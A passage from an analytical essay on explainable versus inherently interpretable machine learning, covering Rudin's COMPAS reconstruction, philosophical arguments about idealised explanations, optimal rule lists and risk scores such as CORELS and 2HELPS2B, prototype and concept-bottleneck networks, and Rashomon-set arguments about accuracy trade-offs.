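Adding race reduced the error every time, but only by 2 or 3%. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small drop in average error can conceal a gap that matters to individuals. If two groups of equal size had the same criminal records but general scores that differed by 0.22 on average, adding group membership to the linear model would reduce its error by about as much as the first row shows. On Rudin and colleagues' own curve, 0.22 is about the difference that four years of age makes to the score of a defendant under 33. Such a gap would not prove that COMPAS uses race, because it could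 come from the answers to questions about work, education and drug use, which Rudin and colleagues did not have.

The wording of their claim also changed. The abstract of an earlier version, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), states that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race". The published abstract adds "other than through age and criminal history", which are the routes many people who worry about bias have in mind.

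Rudin and colleagues make a similar objection to other reconstructions of COMPAS, including one that used a generalized additive model, which they think is probably the right form. A surrogate without the survey answers will use whatever correlated variables it has, so its account of how COMPAS uses age or race may be wrong even when its predictions are good. One response is to consider all the models of a given kind that approximate COMPAS well, as Rudin and two other colleagues did in separate work. They looked for the models that depend on race the most and the least. If even the least dependent model used race heavily, the case against COMPAS would be much stronger.

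### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied in 2020 for Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS. They wrote that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope, as quoted in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). Rudin and colleagues answered there, "It is an equation!" They took the reply to mean that COMPAS may well transform age before weighting it, as they had conjectured.

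If they are right, their work counts against the claim that explanations must be wrong. They worked out an account of a black box from its outputs after the fact, and used it to correct the maker's published description. They admit that only the company could verify the account. It covers only part of the formula, but it can still be right about that part.

Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that defendants do not have this access. In Wisconsin, reports containing a COMPAS score must warn the court that the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

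The company has a better case on the number of inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written in 2018 about a different study, calls the figure of 137 inputs false, because most of these items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. This weakens Rudin's objection about typing errors. If 1% of answers are wrong, about 73% of surveys with 130 answers will contain a mistake, but only about 23% of those with 26 will. Even 23% is a lot when a mistake can affect whether someone goes to jail. Rudin and colleagues found one man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible violence score. They could not tell whether this was a data error or the formula working as designed.

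Another correction concerned criminal history, on which COMPAS had seemed to depend surprisingly little. The company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern. Their first result may therefore have reflected their data more than COMPAS, which is the kind of mistake they had found in ProPublica's work. Publishing the formula would settle how the score uses age and criminal history, and the rejoinder reports that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

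### Understanding through false models

Rudin infers that an explanation that is false in places can't be trusted, but many philosophers of science think that false models can provide understanding, which they distinguish from knowledge. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. He knows why it is warming, but he doesn't understand why, because he can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a volcano as big as Krakatoa erupted. To understand something, in this sense, is to grasp how it depends on other things well enough to answer such questions. Understanding comes in degrees, and feeling that you understand something is not enough.

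Nobody can know something that is false, but people can apparently understand things by means of theories that are partly false. Scientists often put deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, into their models. The standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. It treats molecules as taking up no room and exerting no pull on one another. Real molecules do both, but at low pressure this hardly matters. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C in a 24.6-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of molecules, gives almost the same answer. In a half-litre container the law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. The simple law is false in both cases, but in the first it correctly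 tells a student that the interactions between molecules can be ignored.

The main philosophical reply to Rudin is that explanations can differ from a black box and still help us understand it. Explanations such as LIME's compute differently from the black box and sometimes give different answers, but scientific models also work differently from the things they describe and get some cases wrong. If those two features ruled out understanding, the ideal gas law would give us none. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues for treating LIME as an idealisation of this kind. LIME simplifies the black box, indicates which inputs make a difference to a decision, and focuses on one pattern at the expense of others. A loan applicant may learn that her debt was decisive without learning about the thousands of small interactions that barely affected her score.

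The reply shows that an explanation can be false without being useless. It doesn't show that any actual explanation gives understanding, since a fabricated explanation is false too. Physicists know why the gas law works and roughly when it stops working. A user of LIME needs a comparable reason to think that what the explanation leaves out doesn't matter.

### When an idealisation deceives

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the shortcut. The shortcut had distorted a factor that made a difference to the question people were asking.

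Sullivan proposes that an explanation of a black box is a successful idealisation if it meets four conditions:

- Its purpose suits the setting, such as helping a bank find errors or helping an applicant get a loan next time.
- Its designers have a justified method for deciding what to leave out or distort.
- It passes a test that puts the standards of that method into practice.
- The people who receive it understand what it is for and where its limits lie.

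For explanations that aim to pick out what made a difference, Sullivan considers three possible tests. One requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input, which is perfect fidelity. Another, which she calls elimination, requires that removing the inputs an explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged. If b is the black box and X the full set of inputs, then for every set Y of supposedly irrelevant inputs,

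b(X − Y) = b(X)

The third relaxes either of these by requiring it to hold only with a high enough probability.

In the example of the two groups, elimination detects a flaw that fidelity missed. The surrogate "predict arrest if in group A" treats prior arrests as irrelevant, but blanking the arrest record of any of the 50 people with more than three priors would change the black box's prediction. The surrogate with the cut-off at four priors correctly treats group membership as irrelevant, so it passes elimination despite its lower fidelity. It would still give the wrong answer for someone with exactly four priors, so Sullivan suggests that an explanation may need to pass both tests.

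Sullivan thinks LIME and SHAP run a serious risk of failing. She cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, but she took the success of attacks that hide a model's use of race as a sign that these methods don't reliably satisfy it. This evidence is indirect, because an attack shows that a method can fail when someone sets out to fool it, not how often it fails on an ordinary model.

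The elimination test requires checking that a decision stays the same for every possible value of the other inputs, which Barceló and colleagues showed is hard to do for neural networks. For a single decision, one can instead remove the supposedly irrelevant inputs and run the model again, but someone has to choose what replaces them. A missing income might be replaced with zero or with the average income, and the two choices can give different results.

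An explanation can also fail by serving the wrong purpose. Suppose a lender's model relies mostly on race, but a rejected applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Telling her to pay off $1,000 is good advice if she wants the loan, but it is deceptive if she asked why the lender rejected her, because it conceals the main reason. Sullivan points out that designers often test such advice by asking whether users understand the model, when they should ask whether users can act on the advice. The example also limits the defence that counterfactual explanations can't be false because they come from the model itself, since a true explanation can still mislead by leaving out the main reason.

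### What would make an approximation good enough

Páez is more optimistic about surrogates, but not much more optimistic about LIME. He thinks a simpler model that approximates a black box is the best available way to understand it, if the model fits well enough, comes with a clear statement of its limits, and is simple enough for its intended user. He compares such a model to an underground map, which distorts distances but must show the right stations and connections. Methods that only relate inputs to outputs give what he calls functional understanding. He thinks someone who stops there is treating the black box as an oracle, because patterns found by changing a few inputs may not hold for other inputs.

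Günther and colleagues found that SHAP is informative about a decision tree only if users know the tree's maximum depth, which supports Páez's demand that explanations include their limits. The gas law is useful partly because we can use it to predict how a gas we haven't measured yet will behave. Many explanations, as people now receive them, don't meet that standard, and adding a single fact about the model could improve them. Günther and colleagues also conjecture that only simple models have useful explanations for every case. If they are right, much of Rudin's conclusion follows without the premise that explanations must be wrong.

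Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, sets a lower standard. Judges and officials justify their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted, and nobody demands a description of their brains. Zerilli argues that a similar account of a machine's decision is often enough to assess whether the decision was justified, even if it is neither complete nor faithful, so long as it tracks the system's behaviour. But in the two-group example, the group surrogate tracks the black box in 90% of cases and would still lead a court to condemn the model for a reason it never used. If the roles were reversed, so that the black box used only group membership and the surrogate used prior arrests, fidelity would still be 90%, but a respectable explanation would excuse a discriminatory model. To avoid these errors, tracking would have to include how the system responds when individual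 inputs change, and an explanation that met this requirement would already be partly faithful.

Oh's defence of post-hoc explanation works best where researchers can check the result without relying on the explanation. Oh describes a study of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Attributions suggested that the best-performing network relied on nerve structures and on cells other than the insulin-producing ones that researchers usually emphasise. The researchers also followed up hints about fat cells by measuring their distance from the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The distances were significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body-mass index. These measurements would stand even if the attributions had misdescribed the network. Oh calls the general principle "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation need only be true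 within stated limits. He concedes that he has no measure of how tight those limits should be and relies mainly on this one case.

Oh also answers Rudin directly. He argues that an interpretable model only approximates the world, so someone who accepts it despite its errors has no reason to reject an explanation that approximates a black box. The comparison is reasonable for a scientist studying diabetes, because both are imperfect guides to the disease. But a defendant wants to know why the model rated him as high-risk. An interpretable model's formula shows exactly why, even if it predicts reoffending poorly, while an explanation of a black box may be wrong about the decision as well as about the world.

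The analogy with physics is also limited because physicists have to idealise gases they can't replace with simpler ones, while a court or a hospital can often choose a different model. The idealisation reply may justify using an approximate explanation where a black box is the only option, but it gives no reason to prefer a black box to a readable model that performs as well.

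## How inherently interpretable models are built, and whether they earn the name

Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the field. For example, they might require that predicted risk never falls as a certain input rises, or that predictions obey a law of physics. For tabular data, people usually prefer models with few terms (sparsity). Rudin defends this preference by citing psychological research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

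Taken literally, the definition excludes very little. Almost any model is useful to someone, and a forest of a thousand decision trees would qualify if its predictions always rose with age. Rudin accepts that interpretability comes in degrees, but she also expects an inherently interpretable model to supply its own explanation, one that is faithful to what the model computes. For the model to count as interpretable, people must also be able to follow that explanation. Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a printout of a neural network's weights describes its computation perfectly.

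### Trading errors against length

For a rule list, the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that Rudin builds into training means minimising

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and the designer sets λ (lambda) to 0.01, so an extra rule has to prevent at least 10 errors to be worth adding. A list of three rules that makes 350 errors scores 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. A list of ten rules that makes 320 errors scores 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the short list has the lower, better score despite its 30 extra errors. If λ were 0.004, the scores would be 0.362 and 0.360, and the long list would be slightly better.

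Finding the model with the lowest score is difficult. Older programs add conditions one at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that moment, and later prune the ones that turn out not to help. They don't look for the best combination overall, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When such a model performs badly, nobody can tell whether short lists are too crude for the problem or the program missed a good one.

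### Rule lists that come with a proof

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best-scoring rule list and proves that no other list scores better. Rudin is one of the paper's authors. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this model of who will be arrested again within two years:

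1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list is simple enough that anyone can apply it without a calculator and find faults in it. For example, it predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with three prior offences but not for a woman of 19 with the same record, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at 21. Presumably the data contain too few such women to justify another rule. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences as inputs, CORELS found a list without this oddity. It predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

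The search is hard because there are so many possible lists. In the Florida data, 13 yes-or-no facts about each person combine into about 122 conditions that a rule could use. These can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of ten. No known method is fast for every problem of this kind, but CORELS can usually discard most of the lists without examining them.

CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and keeps track of the lowest score so far. Suppose that score is 0.38, again with 1,000 people and λ at 0.01. CORELS then considers starting a list with two rules that together cover 800 people and misclassify 370 of them. Later rules apply only to the other 200 people, so they can't correct these errors. Any list that starts this way must score at least 0.37 + 0.02 = 0.39, so CORELS discards them all at once.

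Other shortcuts work similarly. A rule that classifies fewer than 10 of the 1,000 people correctly can't improve accuracy enough to offset its penalty of 0.01. If two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, they leave the same people for later rules, so only the more accurate one needs extending. When two people have identical records but only one was arrested again, every possible list gets one of them wrong, so CORELS counts that error in advance. Once it has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found is provably optimal.

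The table shows average running times on 29,595 records of people whom New York police had stopped and then frisked or searched. The task was to predict who was carrying a weapon.

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

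Most of the running time goes into the proof. As λ falls, longer lists become worth considering and the search grows quickly, so the method works best for short lists, which are the ones people can read anyway.

The proof applies only to the training data, the conditions the designer supplied and the chosen λ. It doesn't guarantee that the list will do best on new people, or that it is fair. When Angelino and colleagues included race among the inputs, none of the optimal lists used it. But black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). As a result, among people who were not arrested again, the lists wrongly predicted arrest more often for black people than for white people, as COMPAS does. Angelino and colleagues don't call their models fair, but argue that people can debate a model's fairness much more easily when they can see its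 rules.

### Point scores

Doctors have long estimated a patient's risk by adding up a few points and looking up the total in a table. Experts often chose the points by hand, or fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights. Rounding can ruin a model, since three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they would more than triple a patient's odds. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, found an extreme case in data on a bank's marketing calls, where rounding removed every input and the resulting model gave all customers the same 11.9% chance of opening an account.

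Their algorithm, RiskSLIM, looks for whole-number points directly. It minimises

average of −log(p) + λ × number of inputs that get points

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The first term is small when the model gave high probabilities to the true outcomes. If p is 0.9 the penalty is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1 it is about 2.3. With 87 inputs and whole-number points from −5 to 5, there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ possible scores to choose from.

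Plotted against all possible choices of points, including fractions, the first term forms a smooth bowl. RiskSLIM approximates the bowl from below with flat planes, which are much faster to calculate with. The best score calculated with the planes can't be higher than the true minimum, so it sets a floor. Whenever the search reaches a new whole-number solution, RiskSLIM adds a plane that touches the bowl there, which can raise the floor. When the floor meets the best score found so far, that score is provably optimal. Earlier methods of this type solved each approximate problem completely before adding a plane, and they stalled because every round took longer than the last.

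Ustun and Rudin tried RiskSLIM on six public datasets, with at most five inputs per model and 20 minutes of computing. It proved its model optimal on two. On three others the gap between the floor and the best score was less than 10%, and on a set of spam emails it was 28%. A gap means that the program hasn't ruled out a better model, not that one exists. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes a newer algorithm that produces a collection of good scores within minutes, so experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

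The best-known score from RiskSLIM is 2HELPS2B, which estimates how likely a patient in intensive care is to have a seizure in the next 24 hours. Ustun, Rudin and doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital built it from 5,427 recordings of brain activity (EEGs) from 41 hospitals.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (sharp bursts typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
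| Any of three named patterns (LPD, LRDA or BiPD) | 1 |
| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A patient with earlier seizures and brief rhythmic discharges has three points and a risk of 50%. The second table is logistic regression in another form, with the risk equal to 1/(1 + e^−(total − 3)). The model is simulatable by Lipton's definition. A patient's family could check the addition, but only a trained neurologist can supply most of the inputs, such as whether the EEG contained epileptiform discharges.

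The doctors required that known risk factors only raise the predicted risk. In the pneumonia study, such a constraint would have stopped the model from learning that asthma lowers the risk of death, if someone had thought to apply it to asthma.

The doctors later wanted a score that was quicker to use, with at most four inputs and limits on which EEG measurements could appear together. RiskSLIM found the optimal score under these conditions, with an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for the original. The best rounding method reached only about 0.75 under the same conditions. Someone who had tried only rounding methods might have wrongly blamed the low AUC on the doctors' requirements instead of the search method.

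Hospitals have since tested 2HELPS2B on other patients, including 2,111 people in the study described in *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction*. According to Struck (2020), the remaining risk of seizure falls below 5% after one hour of recording for patients who score 0, after 12 hours for those who score 1, and after 24 hours for those who score 2 or more. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for the US Senate, Rudin calls 2HELPS2B the only AI model in use for monitoring the brain in critical care. She says this is because people can understand it.

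### One curve per variable

A point score can also be a simple additive model, the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Ustun and Rudin's score for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years gives one point for two or more prior arrests and another for five or more. It adds a point if the person is 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one if they are 40 or older. A graph of points against age would therefore step down from 1 to 0 and then to −1.

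With enough steps, a step function can follow almost any curve. Rudin suggests that designers could optimise additive models with techniques similar to those for point scores. Each step adds to the model's size, so the penalty on size also determines how detailed each curve becomes. But a model with a hundred smooth graphs may be harder to understand than one with five step functions, even though both are additive.

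### Networks that compare pictures with stored examples

For photographs, where using fewer pixels doesn't help, Rudin and her colleagues took their idea of interpretability from the way bird experts explain an identification, by pointing to parts of the picture and saying what they resemble. Their network, ProtoPNet, works in four steps:

1. An ordinary neural network turns each region of the photograph into a list of numbers.
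2. ProtoPNet compares these lists with stored ones, called prototypes, which represent parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
3. Each prototype gets a score for how closely the best-matching region resembles it.
4. For each species, the network adds up the weighted scores, and the species with the highest total wins.

Suppose a photograph scores 4, 3, 3 and 2 on the prototypes for the clay-coloured sparrow, and 4, 2, 2 and 1 on those for the chipping sparrow. With equal weights the totals are 12 and 9, so the network classifies the bird as a clay-coloured sparrow. A user can see which regions matched which prototypes and check the totals. Rudin emphasises that these comparisons are the model's actual computation, not a post-hoc explanation.

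Rudin is right about ProtoPNet's later steps, but the first is as opaque as in any other network. ProtoPNet treats two regions as similar if the underlying network gives them similar numbers, and nothing forces those numbers to reflect what people notice. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that deliberately added noise, and even ordinary JPEG compression, could distort the comparisons. In the HIVE study of 2022, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched regions were and found that their ratings differed from the network's. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, conclude from this work that people typically can't predict the similarity scores. They also cite a 2025 paper by Baniecki and Biecek, in which a prototype network represented birds using only prototypes taken from pictures of cars.

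A version of Rudin's objection to the husky and flute maps also applies to ProtoPNet. Its explanations show that one image region matched another, but not whether they matched in colour, outline, file compression or something else. The explanations are faithful because the similarity scores determine the network's answer, but a user who reads "this head looks like that head" may still have the wrong idea of what the network detected.

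Norrenbrock and colleagues tried to repair a related kind of network, in which each class depends on at most five features. They found that a single feature often responded to unrelated things. To study this, they trained networks on a mixture of bird and car photographs, and some features responded to both. Their method groups the images that activate a feature by which internal units switch on, and treats each group as a separate feature. It perfectly separated the birds from the cars in every feature that had mixed them.

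They also tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each picture, the network listed enough possible labels to include the right one 88% of the time. After the repair, the lists were about a third shorter on average with the same 88% guarantee. This is good evidence that the features had become less muddled, but weaker evidence that people would recognise what each new feature stands for, because the researchers judged visual similarity with another neural network instead of asking people.

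### Networks that predict named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts, such as "red wings" or "curved beak", instead of the pictures ProtoPNet uses. One network predicts the concepts, and a second, usually simple, model predicts the species from those concepts alone. People have to label the concepts in the training pictures, but a user who sees that the network has misjudged the beak can correct that concept and get a new prediction.

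Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that the concept scores also carry information unrelated to the concepts. This is called leakage. It can happen because the scores are usually decimals and researchers often train the model's two parts together.

Suppose two species both have red wings, and the first network learns to output 0.90 for species A and 0.99 for species B. The second part then calculates

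score for B = 100 × (red wings − 0.95)

This gives −5 for the first bird and +4 for the second, so the model classifies both correctly. A user sees "red wings: yes" both times and can't see why the answers differ. If she confirms that the first bird's wings are red by changing 0.90 to 1, the score becomes +5 and the model switches to the wrong species, even though her change agrees with the "yes" she was shown.

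One remedy is to train the second part on people's yes-or-no labels instead of the first network's outputs. Those labels don't distinguish 0.90 from 0.99, so the second part can't learn to rely on the difference. But if red wings is the only concept, the model can no longer tell the two species apart. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that the obvious remedies did not fully solve the problem.

Another approach is to let the extra information in openly, through a separate channel called a residual:

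output = part based on concepts + residual

If both parts are trained together, the residual may learn what the concepts could have predicted. *The Standard Interpretable Model* recommends training the concept part as if there were no residual, then letting the residual learn only what is left. Users can then switch the residual off and see what the concepts predict by themselves. But the residual is still a black box, and it can determine the answer, as when the concepts contribute +2 towards "sparrow" and the residual contributes −3.

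Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many researchers now use large AI models to do it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* tested three such models on pictures of a handwritten digit in increasingly deep shades of red. All three often ranked the shades wrongly, and two sometimes changed their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. The researchers corrected the model that made the most mistakes without retraining it. They matched each test picture to the nearest of a set of examples already sorted by redness, which put all the pictures in the right order. The model's image network had evidently captured the shades, but the model didn't use this information properly when it answered questions.

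### Showing that a model deserves the label

In a 2020 paper on natural language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone shows it to be true, and that such models should face the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc explanations. They based this partly on the history of attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly it draws on each word. Many researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. The example of ProtoPNet suggests that testing faithfulness alone isn't enough.

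Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test that also covers what a model's parts mean. Someone who calls a model inherently explainable must divide it into parts and state what each part does, with evidence that the intended audience accepts. They must do the same for every way the parts combine, until the account covers the whole model. For ProtoPNet, one such statement might be "this prototype responds to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow". A change in the score caused by file compression would count against the statement.

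A regression with five variables passes easily. One with 10,000 variables is harder to judge. Each weight has a clear meaning, and they do all add up, but Merry and colleagues reply that "10,000 things add up" explains nothing to most audiences. They think such a model could pass only if its variables fell into meaningful groups, such as lab results and medications. This supports Lipton's view that a linear form doesn't make a model interpretable.

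Decision trees pass the test more easily. Merry and colleagues accept each path as a rule and consider it enough to add that exactly one path applies to each case. For a tree with a million paths, that statement is as uninformative as the one about 10,000 variables. Their argument against dense networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, also has a gap. They calculate that even a small one with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to examine for meaning, and conclude that the search is hopeless. But RiskSLIM has a comparable number of possible scores to choose from and often finds the best one. The search is difficult because nobody has a formula for "meaningful" that would let a program discard most of the candidates.

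As a demonstration, Merry and colleagues explained the whole of PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke over five years. It has 12 variables and three terms for pairs of variables. The explanation covers each variable, then four groups, then the whole model. For example, each extra year of age raises the risk by 7 to 8%, so ten years roughly double it. The researchers drafted the explanation with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications. They suggest that readers who accept it confirm that the test works, but it is meant for academics who know predictive models, and their acceptance would not show that patients understand it. They also warn that a fully explained model can be wrong about the world, as with the pneumonia model, which would have passed the test with its asthma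 pattern intact.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* offers three conditions that researchers can check by calculation:

- When the user thinks a concept applies more strongly, the model's score for that concept must also rise.
- Changes to the input that leave every concept score the same must not alter the prediction.
- The model must combine the concepts in a way that is simple enough for the user to reason about.

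Linear models and decision trees fail all three conditions of this standard, because nothing ensures that their inputs are concepts the user shares, and the other two conditions depend on that. ProtoPNet meets the second and third, and could meet the first if someone corrected the meaning of its prototypes after training. Concept bottlenecks also meet the second and third by design, but their training only encourages them to meet the first.

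It is strange to rate the three-rule list lower than ProtoPNet. The ratings reflect what a model's design guarantees, and nothing in a rule list guarantees that its columns mean what readers think. That can matter even for simple tables. In their study of COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues counted charges, while the company counted arrests. But a footnote can define "prior offence", and no one knows how to write a similar footnote for a prototype. For tabular data, the rating is a poor guide to which model people will understand better.

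The conditions can also miss leakage. In practice, researchers check the first one on pairs of examples that the user scores differently. Someone who marks wings only as red or not red gives both birds in the earlier example the same score, so the check doesn't cover the gap between 0.90 and 0.99. The prediction depends only on the concept score and follows a straight line, which satisfies the other two conditions. The leaky model therefore passes, although it would mislead anyone who tried to correct it. In its experiments, *The Standard Interpretable Model* guards against leakage separately by training the last stage on the concept labels.

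*The Standard Interpretable Model* leaves it to user studies to determine which concepts people know and how complicated a formula they can handle. Few people would doubt that a judge can follow three rules, but researchers would need to test whether doctors can follow Caruana and colleagues' hospital-readmission model, which has 4,456 terms.

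## Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

A hospital could agree that readable models are easier to check and still choose a black box because it expects the black box to make fewer mistakes. Many people think they must choose between an accurate model nobody can follow and a readable one that predicts less well, as Grote and Buchholz describe in *Shaking up the dogma*. They say a real trade-off requires that it be impossible to have both accuracy and readability, and that the choice be hard because each option is better in some respect.

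DARPA's 2016 announcement included a chart illustrating the belief that methods lose accuracy as they become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart plots no data and that its axes have no units. She also asks which algorithms it compares. Comparing CART, Breiman's 1984 program for growing decision trees, with a 2018 neural network would be a poor test of decision trees, because CART, like some other older programs, can miss the best model. Rudin thinks Breiman made the same mistake of judging trees by CART when he gave them a B for prediction.

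### What Rudin claims

Someone who denies the trade-off may mean one of three things:

- Accuracy and interpretability don't *have to* conflict. One problem with a readable model as accurate as any other is enough to show this.
- They usually don't conflict for tabular data with noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if people with identical records can turn out differently, as with loan defaults or rearrests.
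- They don't conflict for any problem at all.

In 2019 Rudin called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and said that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data. She was firmer in her 2023 statement to the US Senate, writing that "interpretable models are as accurate as black box models for tabular data", though she also wrote that computer vision, speech recognition and language generation benefit from very complex models. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she speaks of "a lot of high-stakes problems", such as loans, criminal risk and health care, and says nobody knows what interpretability means for large language models. So she claims that interpretable models match black boxes on noisy tabular data, sometimes without the qualifier "usually", but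 she doesn't claim that accuracy and interpretability never conflict.

Rudin accepts that image classifiers have to be complex, but thinks people can still see how they reach their predictions. By 2019 her group had trained networks like ProtoPNet to be about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. This is evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if people can understand how ProtoPNet compares image regions, and later studies cast doubt on that.

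Rudin attributes the difference between the two kinds of problem to how certain the answer is. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so classifiers can keep improving until they are almost never wrong. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as whether he finds a job, so every model's accuracy soon reaches a limit.

### Why noise might favour simple models

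Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He used it to criticize statisticians who assumed their own formula described nature's mechanism, since another formula might fit just as well. Rudin uses the effect to argue against Breiman's belief that accurate models must be complex.

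Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the idea a formal definition. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(F, ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

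If the best tree gets 30% of cases wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class that gets at most 31% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

The argument for simple models then runs as follows:

1. When outcomes are noisy, many models are nearly as good as the best one.
2. A large and varied set of good models probably includes some simple ones.
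3. So an accurate simple model probably exists, even if nobody has found it yet.

Noise in the outcomes narrows the accuracy gap between models. Suppose a complex rule determines an outcome exactly, and a simple model gets 10% of cases wrong. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complex rule is wrong 30% of the time, and the simple model is wrong 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. The gap falls from ten percentage points to four, which researchers could still measure in a large enough dataset.

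Noise also makes complex models harder to train, because they fit chance patterns in the training data that don't recur. Semenova, Chen and colleagues develop this into a longer argument in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). The table shows how well each step is supported. The last row comes from the 2019 paper.

| Step | Support | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's errors more variable | Proved | Chance reverses some outcomes, at a uniform rate or at certain rates that vary between cases |
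| More variable errors widen the gap between training and test results | Proved only as an upper limit, but visible in experiments on four datasets | The class has finitely many models |
| Analysts notice the gap and switch to simpler models, which then test at least as well | Simulated with CART, where cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out cases) chose shallower trees as noise rose | The analyst tests models properly |
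| A larger share of the simpler class is near its best | Proved for full decision trees, and measured on 19 datasets | Some inputs are too weak to give a good model alone, and every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong |
| A large set of good complex models contains simple ones | Proved | Small changes to a model change its loss only slightly, and every good complex model has a simple one close to it |

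The upper limit in the second row is

test error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ) )

Here n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of models whose true error is near the best, σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance reverses a fifth of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26% of the time and the variance rises to 0.19. A higher limit doesn't prove that the gap grows, which is why the experiments matter. Because n is in the denominator, about twice as many training cases would offset this much noise. The case for simple models is therefore stronger for a hospital with 2,000 patients than for a lender with 20 million customers.

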